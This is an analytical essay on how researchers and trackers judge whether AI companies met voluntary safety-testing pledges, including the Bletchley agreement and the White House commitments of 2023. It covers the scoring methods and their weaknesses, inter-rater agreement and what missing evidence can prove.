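# Judging Whether an AI Safety-Testing Commitment Has Been Met When Little Is Public

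## What a safety-testing commitment is and how outsiders rate one

A safety-testing commitment is a public promise by an AI company to test its models for harmful abilities or bad behavior, or to report on such tests. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.) Companies have been making these promises to governments since 2023. Most are voluntary, and a company that breaks one usually faces no penalty. Companies also keep most of the evidence private. Researchers, nonprofits and journalists now check whether companies keep their promises, and some publish trackers, which are tables or indexes that rate companies on their commitments or safety practices.

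Four sets of promises come up again and again:

- July 2023, White House: seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments, the first of them on testing. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).
- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: at a summit on AI safety, companies agreed to let governments test new models, though nobody published a text of the promise.
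- May 2024, Seoul: companies promised to publish safety policies, under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- September 2026, White House: leaders of six companies signed an accord that includes outside audits, as Deutscher reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

### Kinds of testing, and where the results appear

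Safety testing is any planned attempt, before or after a model's release, to find out whether it can do harm or behaves badly. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The practice comes from cybersecurity and is loosely defined. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition would cover both two days of testing by a dozen volunteers and a months-long campaign by weapons specialists. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature and concluded that the term's precise meaning was still unclear.

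A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It measures how far an ability goes, often on set tasks with a score, whereas red-teamers look for ways to bring out bad behavior. One of the threat scenarios in Meta's safety policy is an AI that breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. To evaluate a model for that, testers could put it in a replica of such a network and record how far it gets. Red-teaming and capability evaluations can give opposite results for the same model, because a model may refuse a thousand hostile requests and still have the dangerous ability, or refuse none and be too weak to help with serious harm.

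A company can run either kind of test with its own staff or bring in outsiders, who may be individual experts, specialist firms or government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The terms of access vary a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed memoranda that gave the US government's AI safety institute direct access to their models. Testing is pre-deployment if the testers finish it, or at least begin it, before the public can use the model.

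Developers mostly report test results in a model card, also called a system card, which also describes the model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 all describe red-teaming by outsiders. A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which tests it runs and what it does when a model proves dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. A California law, SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

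A rater needs to distinguish a company's framework, which sets out what it has undertaken to keep doing, from a model card, which records what it did once. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and excluded model cards and research papers from the evidence partly for this reason. They point out that Anthropic described a form of open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper. If the practice is missing from the company's current framework, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic continued it or tried it and dropped it.

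### One promise, taken apart

A company might announce, "Outside experts will test our most capable models before release." Even a commitment that sounds this definite is hard to rate until the rater settles who will do the testing, which models they will test, which tests they will run, by when, and what would prove that they did.

"Outside experts" could mean a government institute, a paid consultancy or a few academics with a free account. Real promises also leave such terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observed that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to make them or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in strict rules, but the gap is real. One of her examples is an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it now reviews.

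Which models count as "most capable" depends on the comparison. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any that anyone had released. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company a year behind the leaders could release the strongest model it had ever built without having to test it. A company may also decide that smaller versions and updates don't count as new models.

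A company can fall short of a testing commitment through its choice of test alone. A year after the first White House signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments explicitly mention. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test for this and said it assessed autonomous cyber capabilities instead. That assessment is partly relevant, since a program may have to break into other machines before it can spread to them, but it is not the test Meta had promised.

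The date of the test also matters. A test "before release" could end a month before launch, leaving time to fix what the testers find, or begin the evening before, leaving none. Companies also often release a model in stages, first to staff, then to selected customers, then as a public preview, and finally to everyone. If "release" means the final version, a company can admit outside testers after the preview has opened and still claim to have kept its commitment.

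Like most real promises, the invented one doesn't require the company to show any evidence. Wang and colleagues note that of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company can therefore do everything it promised without publishing anything for a rater to assess. For the invented promise, good proof would be a model card that names the testers, the model version, the tests and the dates, ideally with a statement from the testers.

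A company can fail one part of a commitment while meeting the others. Suppose it hires a respected laboratory, hands over its best model three weeks before launch, and publishes all the details, but asks the laboratory to test only for biological weapons risks when it had promised to cover cyberattacks too. It has failed only on the choice of test. If the laboratory instead runs every promised test but starts a week after launch, the company has failed only on timing. "Met" is a demanding verdict because one clear failure is enough to rule it out. A rater who is 90 percent sure of each of the first four parts, and treats them as independent, is only about 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴).

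### How a tracker works

A tracker applies this kind of analysis to many companies at once. The raters break each commitment into indicators (narrow questions that evidence can answer), search for the evidence, score each indicator and add up the scores. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitment on red-teaming into three indicators: whether the company red-teamed its models internally, whether it did so with outsiders, and whether the tests covered the risks that the commitment lists. With the other seven commitments, they had 30 indicators, all yes-or-no questions. The researchers collected company documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every question, and the whole group settled the disagreements. A company's total is its percentage of yes answers, so OpenAI, with 25 out of 30, got 83.3 percent.

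A rating depends heavily on its evidence standard, which sets what sources count and how much proof a verdict needs. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had published, which excluded leaks and press reports. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and graded them on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, uses the same steps of choosing indicators, collecting evidence and grading, but accepts more kinds of evidence. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They drew on policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies filled in.

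Total scores also depend on how each area is weighted, and they obscure differences between areas. Stelling and colleagues weighted four areas of risk management equally. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, for an average of 34, the highest in the study. OpenAI averaged one point less, with scores of 32, 28, 38 and 35. OpenAI did better on identifying and analyzing risks, and Anthropic did better on treating them and on governance. For judging whether a company kept a particular promise, the line for that promise is more useful than the total.

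### Four verdicts

A commitment is met when the evidence shows that the company did every part of it, partly met when it shows that the company did some parts and failed on others, and not met when it shows that the company did not do what it promised. The verdict is "cannot be determined" when there is too little evidence to choose among these three.

People easily confuse the last two ratings. "Not met" means the evidence shows that the company broke its promise, while "cannot be determined" means there isn't enough evidence to tell. If the company with the invented promise admits that no outsider saw the model until after launch, it broke the promise. If its model card just doesn't mention outsiders, they may have tested the model under a confidentiality agreement or not tested it at all. Promises to publish are different, because the missing document is itself the breach. If a company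 promised a report by February and has none on its website in March, a rater can tell without inside knowledge that it has not met its commitment.

Many scales do not distinguish a broken promise from missing evidence. In the tracker by Wang and colleagues, a 0 means that the search did not find sufficient public documentation, and they acknowledge that a company with a 0 may still have kept its promise. A reader who sees only the table will probably take the 0 for a broken promise. The problem predates AI commitments. The G20 Research Group, which checks whether governments do what they agreed at summits, has used a scale with no value for missing evidence. On that scale, +1 means full compliance, 0 means partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 means failure or action against the goal.

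A single label is sometimes too coarse. If public documents prove that qualified outsiders ran the right tests on the right model but don't include dates, the most accurate verdict is "at least partly met, timing unknown".

### Does it exist, is it any good, is it followed

Ratings often conflate three separate questions. Has the company produced what it promised, such as a policy or a testing program? Would that policy or program identify a dangerous model? Does the company follow it, even when a launch date is close and a rival has just released something?

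Stelling and colleagues state explicitly that they rate whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company kept it. A company can score well for defining the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous, even if that level is too high to identify a dangerous model in time. It can also earn credit for promising outside audits, even if it then chooses auditors who lack the necessary expertise. On follow-through, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

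Rankings can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Both results can be right, because Stelling and colleagues measured how explicit the written commitments were, while broader trackers also give credit for work such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is more explicit, and Google DeepMind's has more phrases such as "if deemed necessary", but neither pair of scores measures whether Meta keeps its promises.

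### Two ways to get it wrong

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their rating method may overrate a company that has detailed commitments but follows through poorly, and underrate one that has sound practices but sparse documentation. They add that outsiders cannot tell such cases apart without independent audits.

False credit hurts the people who rely on the promise, including customers choosing a supplier and legislators deciding whether voluntary promises are enough. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it changes nothing. False credit is also unfair to any competitor that paid for real tests and gets the same mark. A false condemnation first hurts the company and the testers whose work it dismisses. The public may be harmed later, if companies conclude that it is safer to make vague promises, or none, than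 precise ones. The risk of false condemnation is greatest when a company has good reasons for secrecy, such as withholding details that would help an attacker or lacking the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government.

Requiring stronger evidence means crediting fewer broken promises but failing more companies that kept theirs. Suppose ten companies make the invented promise. Six keep it, but only three of those publish proof. Four break it and publish only assurances. A rater who takes every company at its word credits four broken promises, while one who marks every unproven case "not met" wrongly fails three companies that did the work. A rater who marks the unproven cases "cannot be determined" avoids both errors, but rates only three companies "met" and leaves the other seven undecided.

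Those seven inconclusive ratings benefit the four companies that broke their commitments, which is the main argument against using the label freely. Wang and colleagues chose the harsher rule, arguing that the commitments were public and high-profile and that the companies had advocated transparency. Under their rule, a company can raise its score by publishing what it did, and one that did the work but published nothing gets the same 0 as one that did nothing.

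## Bletchley, 2023: a promise of government testing with no published text

On 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to test new models together before release. By the following May, critics were accusing companies of breaking the agreement. To judge that accusation, a rater first has to establish what the companies promised. The UK government published a speech, a press release and a formal statement on the day of the announcement, but none of them contains a commitment by a named company to give a model to a government before release.

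### The pledge of June 2023

The clearest pledge of access came before the summit. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and each agreed to give his government prerelease access, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he told a London tech conference that they had committed to "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

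Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not agreed with them on what "access" meant. It could mean the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or just a link to a model on the company's own computers, where its staff could watch the tests. The government asked for the weights but dropped the request because the companies would not consider handing them over. The two sides agreed that the tests would run on the companies' servers and that the companies would keep no logs.

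The "or" in the pledge is also a problem. A company could meet the pledge as Sunak reported it by giving officials priority over other users on launch day, without showing them anything beforehand.

### Three documents from one day

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". He did not name any company or explain how much deeper the access would go.

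The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, gives different timing, with tests both before and after models are released. It quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both welcomed the new AI Safety Institute (AISI), as it was then called. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised it access to a model.

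The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the testing session, is the closest thing to a text of the agreement. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, which together "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Under the statement, developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", before and after deployment.

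That last phrase matters for the later dispute because most of the listed companies are American. On a plain reading, their models fall to the US government, and the UK's share is mainly Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Another sentence preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed, so the UK is not excluded, but nothing in the statement entitles AISI to see an American model. The only task with a date is AISI's own, to have its tests ready for the models expected in 2024.

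### What the prime minister's representative told Parliament

A much firmer version of the agreement appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Commons hearing six days after the summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The statement has ten names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

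An MP asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford referred her to the statement, where he said she would see that "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The statement contains no such sentence. Clifford had worked on the summit, so he may have been describing something the companies agreed to orally, or he may have read too much into the statement. He added that the agreement was non-binding, that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", and that officials were still negotiating the detailed access agreements with three of them.

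Press coverage didn't clear this up. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others had signed on to a non-binding agreement. Quartz named OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI among those that had agreed to deepen access. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* said it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding.

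| Source | Companies | Models | Timing | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 pledge, in TIME | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Unspecified | "Early or priority" | Give access for research and safety |
| Speech by Sunak | None named | "New AI models" | Before release | Work with governments on testing; deepen existing access |
| UK government press release | None named as parties | Next generation | Before and after release | Work with governments on testing |
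| UK government statement | Ten named | Next generation | Before and after deployment | Recognize the importance of collaborating on tests |
| Clifford, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Nine | Next generation, expected in 2024 | Before release | Work with governments on tests for extreme risks |

### The dispute of 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to unreleased models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarized the article in its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

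The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* reported the companies' answers. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without first letting AISI test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to comply with American regulations. Other sources at the companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and slowing launches.

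Critics took this as proof that companies don't keep voluntary promises. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) described the voluntary agreements as fraying and called for legal powers to compel access and block unsafe releases. The committee was more careful, writing that a refusal would be "a contravention of the reported agreement". It asked the government to name any company that had refused and give its reasons.

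The newsletter's revision shows how hard the charge was to word. The copy on the forum LessWrong, *AISN #34*, still has the original opening, which says that leading labs had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" and that Politico's reporting "shows" the commitments had fallen through. Readers on another forum objected that they knew of no good source for such a commitment. The author then rewrote the opening to say that Sunak "announced" a commitment to work together on testing and that the reporting "suggests" it fell through, but did not change the heading, which accuses the labs of failing to uphold their commitments.

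In the exchange under the Center for AI Safety's post, the author made the best argument for the critics. Sunak had announced the agreement in public, and when the companies were asked why they had not shared their models, they cited practical difficulties and jurisdiction. None was quoted as denying that it had agreed to anything, and a company accused of breaking a promise it never made would normally point that out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also believed there was an agreement. In its *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), its chair referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies since.

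A reader replied that the agreement was probably just the summit's session on safety testing, whose statement contains no specific commitments. The author conceded that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had not violated it. A company could also have stayed quiet because it was negotiating access with AISI and had little to gain from contradicting a prime minister who had presented the deal as a triumph. Meta's answer fits the statement, which gives each government a role in testing the models developed in its own country.

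The lack of denials is decent evidence that the companies had agreed to something, but very weak evidence of what they had agreed to. A company that had agreed only to "collaborate on testing" would also have had no reason to deny that there was an agreement.

### Three possible verdicts

A verdict of **not met** depends on Clifford's version of the promise, because the published statement contains no definite commitment that a company could break. On his version, this verdict is easiest to support for Anthropic, because Claude 3 was already out. Even so, a rater would have to rule out a test by the US government, since Clifford spoke of testing with "Governments". It is also debatable whether Claude 3 belonged to the next generation, which he expected to cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4.

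The case against OpenAI was weaker in April 2024. The committee's summary refers to models that OpenAI had not yet released, so the company could not yet have missed a pre-release test. The case against Meta depends on whether it made the promise. Meta was not part of the June 2023 pledge, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had promised AISI prerelease access. Only the Bletchley agreement could bind Meta, and its published statement is vaguer than any of the others.

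**Spirit broken.** The newsletter's author concluded that there was probably a handshake agreement and that the companies violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. This is a reasonable reading of events, perhaps the most likely one, but it makes a poor rating because raters can disagree about what the spirit was. If the idea was that AISI would see every major model before launch, Anthropic broke it with Claude 3. Anthropic was slow but kept to the agreement if the idea was that companies and governments would build up joint testing over time, since AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release later that year.

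**No ratable commitment** fits the published texts best. It differs from "cannot be determined" because the promise itself is missing, and more evidence about the companies' conduct would not supply it. Even if AISI published a dated log of every model it has tested, raters would still not know which of those tests the companies had promised.

One objection to this verdict is that it rewards vagueness. The companies shared the credit for a "landmark agreement" in November and escape blame in April because there is no published text. A tracker can reduce this benefit by withholding credit as well as blame. It should not mark Google DeepMind, which did give access, as "met" for Bletchley, or Anthropic as "not met". The entry can record that the government announced a promise whose terms it never published.

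A verdict therefore needs the text of a promise, the name of whoever made it and a date, which can be an event such as a model's release. All three must belong to the same promise. The June 2023 pledge has quoted words and three named companies but no date by which access was due. The Bletchley statement has a text and ten names, and it specifies when tests should happen, but the companies in it promise no access. Clifford's account has a promise and a time limit, but in his words rather than the companies'. A rater who combines the names from the statement, the promise from Clifford and the phrase "before they are released" from Sunak creates a commitment that no company is on record as making. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, by contrast, are in writing.

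### AISI's access since then

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gained more access over time. In its May 2024 report, it counted one frontier model that it had tested before deployment. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. The evidence is stronger for two of those three. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in documents that accompanied each launch, while the account of the test of Google's Gemini Ultra relies on three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

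In October 2025, a technology minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That total includes tests done both before and after release, so it can't show how often AISI tested models before release. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reported that AISI had no access to at least one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, before its release.

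AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos that April but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. The arrangement was still voluntary, as it had been in 2023.

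## The White House commitments of 2023: scoring sixteen companies on yes-or-no questions

Unlike the Bletchley agreement, the White House commitments of 2023 have a published text and a known list of signatories, so a rater can start by checking whether the companies kept them. Wang and colleagues made the fullest attempt to do this in a study first posted in August 2025, which scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, and the average was about 53 percent.

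Many points went to companies that did little or nothing to earn them, and many of the zeros went to companies that may have done the work without publishing it. The scores therefore don't show that companies kept about half of what they promised.

### From eight commitments to 480 decisions

The White House text runs to three pages and sets no threshold for how much is enough. The researchers split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase quoted from the text. The seventh commitment, for example, has separate indicators for empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators each required 480 decisions.

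Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers over a finer scale because a narrow question leaves less to the scorer's judgment, though they concede that this loses information. The answers in their score table add up as follows:

| Commitment | Questions per company | Yes answers, all companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 33 of 64 | 52% |
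| Security of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Watermarking and labeling of AI content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| All | 30 | 255 of 480 | 53% |

All 30 questions count equally, so commitments with more questions carry more weight in the score. Public reporting has seven questions and red-teaming has only three, so a company could fail every red-teaming question and still score 90 percent.

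Splitting a promise into separate questions can also change what it requires. Under the fourth commitment, a company must either set up a bounty, contest or prize for people who report weaknesses in its AI systems, or add those systems to an existing bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The researchers scored each option as a separate question. Google added AI to its existing program and got one point out of two. Inflection had no existing program, so it started a new one for its AI, but it lost a point for not extending an older one. By the researchers' own answers, eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, so half kept the promise as written, but the published average for this commitment is 34 percent.

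The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand. They also used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to run an automated search for every pair of company and question, and checked the documents it found. Most companies had at least 15 months between signing and the cut-off of 31 December 2024. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had five months, which may explain part of its low score.

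When a question concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship. Some of their choices are debatable. They used Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had already released Gemini 1.5. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model that the promise probably never covered. When Microsoft signed in July 2023, the promise applied only to models more powerful than any on the market.

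The two scorers had to support each score with a source and a quotation. The researchers developed the detailed criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. This is a common way to build a rubric, but it means they had already read many of the companies' documents when they decided how strict to be.

### Three questions on red-teaming

| Question | What a company had to show | Yes |
|---|---|---|
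| Internal red-teaming | Tests by its own staff, described separately from outsiders' tests, that cover misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 of 16 |
| External red-teaming | An organized exercise with independent experts, including a description of what they did; a bug bounty does not count | 8 of 16 |
| Coverage of risks | Tests of every risk listed in the commitment: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias | 2 of 16 |

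Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI passed the question on internal red-teaming. Most of the nine companies that failed had published something about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but scored 0 because it did not say which risks they covered. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection failed for much the same reason, and Stability AI failed because it did not say whether staff or outsiders had done the testing. Cohere, Palantir and Scale AI were the only companies for which the researchers found no internal red-teaming at all.

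More companies passed on external red-teaming than on internal, even though it is easier to use one's own staff. This is because of the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023, a public event at which visitors attacked chatbots from several companies. For Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, taking part in this event is the only evidence Wang and colleagues give for awarding the point. The White House text calls for outside testing of "all major public releases of new models within scope", and taking part in a single event does not establish that a company did this. Without those four companies, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have passed. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but got a 0 because it did not describe how the testers worked.

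Amazon's 0 on the same question looks like a mistake, or at least was given for the wrong reason. The researchers recorded that they had found no relevant evidence, but *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) has a section headed "External Red Teaming". The researchers cite the 2024 edition of that report in another row of their table, where they note that Amazon used outside red-teamers but did not publish the results. Amazon may still score 0 if it described the testers' work in too little detail, but the reason would then be insufficient evidence rather than no evidence.

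Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on coverage of risks. Google lost the point for leaving out tool use, Microsoft for leaving out self-replication, and Amazon and Meta for leaving out both. In explaining Anthropic's pass, the researchers cited national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Elsewhere in the table, they credited Anthropic with testing whether its model could replicate on its own. A rater who applied the criterion to Anthropic as strictly as to Google would also want evidence on tool use.

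### Points that cost nothing

Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on watermarking, which means marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognize them. Eight of the 16 companies (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) got full marks because their main models produce neither. Amazon got one of its four points because its Nova models have no audio. In all, companies got 33 of the 59 points awarded for this commitment because their main models don't produce the kind of output in question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies satisfy these questions "vacuously", and report a lower average, 83.9 percent, for the companies with audio or image models.

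A 0 on watermarking would be unfair to a company that makes no images, but the researchers could have left the watermarking questions out of that company's total instead of raising its score. Inflection has 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent. Without the four watermarking questions, it would have 7 out of 26, or 27 percent, and its lead over Apple would shrink from 23 percentage points to 14. One of the four, on whether the company works with others in the industry on ways to distinguish AI-made content, arguably applies to every company, including those without an image model.

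Points for information sharing were also easy to earn, and 30 of the 33 were for belonging to some group. The companies had promised to "establish or join a forum" for developing safety standards, and all 16 got the point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a US government agency set up. That score is correct, because joining was all they had promised, but it doesn't show what any of them did after joining. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each got two more points for belonging to it, and IBM and Salesforce each got one more for belonging to the AI Alliance.

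This affects one of the study's main findings, that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have the six highest scores. They average 74 percent, compared with about 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership alone accounts for 6.7 percentage points of each member's score, but most of the gap remains without those points. Companies that signed early also tend to score higher than those that signed later.

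Points given by default also explain why Wang and colleagues report two averages for the security of model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, for a total of 48. In the score table, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two points each and Amazon and Google have one each, which makes eight, or 16.7 percent. Palantir has three more by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones). Including those gives 11 of 48, or 22.9 percent.

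The paper mixes the two counts. The researchers write that 11 companies, including Palantir, scored 0 on weight security and that none got full marks. Both statements are true only under the count that gives the lower average. With the default points, ten companies scored 0 and Palantir is the only one with a perfect score. If the questions don't apply to Palantir, it makes sense to leave the company out of the average, which gives 8 of 45, or 17.8 percent.

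Palantir's published total of 36.7 percent omits the same three points. It corresponds to 11 yes answers, but the table has 14. Including the three points raises the overall average only slightly, from 52.5 to 53.1 percent. Different versions of the abstract give 52, 53 and 54 percent.

Companies got 52 of their 255 points, about a fifth, either for joining one consortium or because they did not make a product to which the watermarking or weight-security commitment applied.

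### How often the two scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". But two people answering at random would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the scorers achieved. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

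The amount of chance agreement depends on how often each scorer answers yes. The researchers published the final scores, not each scorer's first answers, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose that each scorer answered yes 53 percent of the time, as in the final scores. By chance, both would then say yes in 0.53 × 0.53 of the cases and both would say no in 0.47 × 0.47:

- Chance agreement = 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50
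- Kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

On the most common scale, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate, and "substantial" starts at 0.61. The assumed share of yes answers matters little, since kappa would be 0.49 if both scorers had answered yes only 40 percent of the time.

Even a kappa of 0.51 may overstate agreement on the harder judgments. The 52 free points follow from simple rules, so the scorers may have agreed on all of them. If they did, they agreed on 311 of the other 428 answers (73 percent), for a kappa of about 0.45.

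The group had to settle the remaining 117 answers, about seven per company. Discussion may well have improved them, for instance when one scorer had found a document that the other had missed. But each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the top four companies are one answer apart, with OpenAI at 25 points, Anthropic at 24, Google at 23 and Microsoft at 22. The text of one version of the paper gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same 83.3 percent as OpenAI, although its table supports 80.0 and 73.3. The order at the top is therefore weak evidence of real differences. The 21-answer gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide for about seven disputed answers per company to close.

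### What silence proves

The free points inflate the scores, but the rule for zeros may lower them. A 0 is stronger evidence that a company doesn't follow a practice when the company would be likely to publish the practice if it did.

It is easy to judge whether a company has a bug bounty for its AI systems. Suppose 100 companies have one and 100 don't, and 90 percent of those with a bounty announce it. That leaves 110 companies that haven't announced a bounty, of which 10 have one. A company that hasn't announced a bounty therefore has about a 9 percent chance of having one.

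Now suppose the practice is protecting model weights from theft, and only 20 percent of the companies that do it publish anything about it. Then 80 companies that protect their weights stay silent, along with the 100 that don't protect them. The chance that a silent company protects its weights is 80 in 180, or 44 percent. It was 50 percent before anyone searched, so silence is very weak evidence that a company doesn't protect its weights.

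This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. With even starting odds and a publishing rate of *p*, the chance that a silent company has the practice is (1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*). The formula assumes that no company falsely claims the practice and that the search finds everything the companies have published. The second assumption is doubtful because, as Wang and colleagues note, companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. If a search finds only four out of five published announcements, the chance that a silent company has a bug bounty rises from 9 percent to 22 percent.

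The two publishing rates are illustrative, but both are plausible. A company has good reason to announce a bounty, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts few reports. It has less reason to announce its security measures. Apart from Palantir, which got its points by default, only Anthropic got the point for a program to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal the weights. If seven or eight of the 15 companies other than Palantir had such a program, including Anthropic, the publishing rate was about 13 percent.

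Given these figures, the zeros on weight security are only weak evidence that the 11 companies that received them don't follow the practices. With even odds and a publishing rate of 20 percent, about five of the 11 would be expected to follow any given one of the three practices, such as limiting access to the weights to staff who need it (11 × 0.44 ≈ 4.9). The scores don't show which companies those are. Without Palantir, the estimate would be four or five of ten.

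Even odds are probably too low a starting point for some companies, such as IBM and Nvidia, which sell related security services to clients. If a rater starts out 80 percent confident that such a company protects its own models, the company's silence should lower that confidence only to 76 percent. Other companies gave partial information. Cohere wrote that it restricts access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, and Meta wrote that it intended to detect insider threats. The researchers reasonably ruled that neither statement proved the practice in question, but both make it somewhat more likely.

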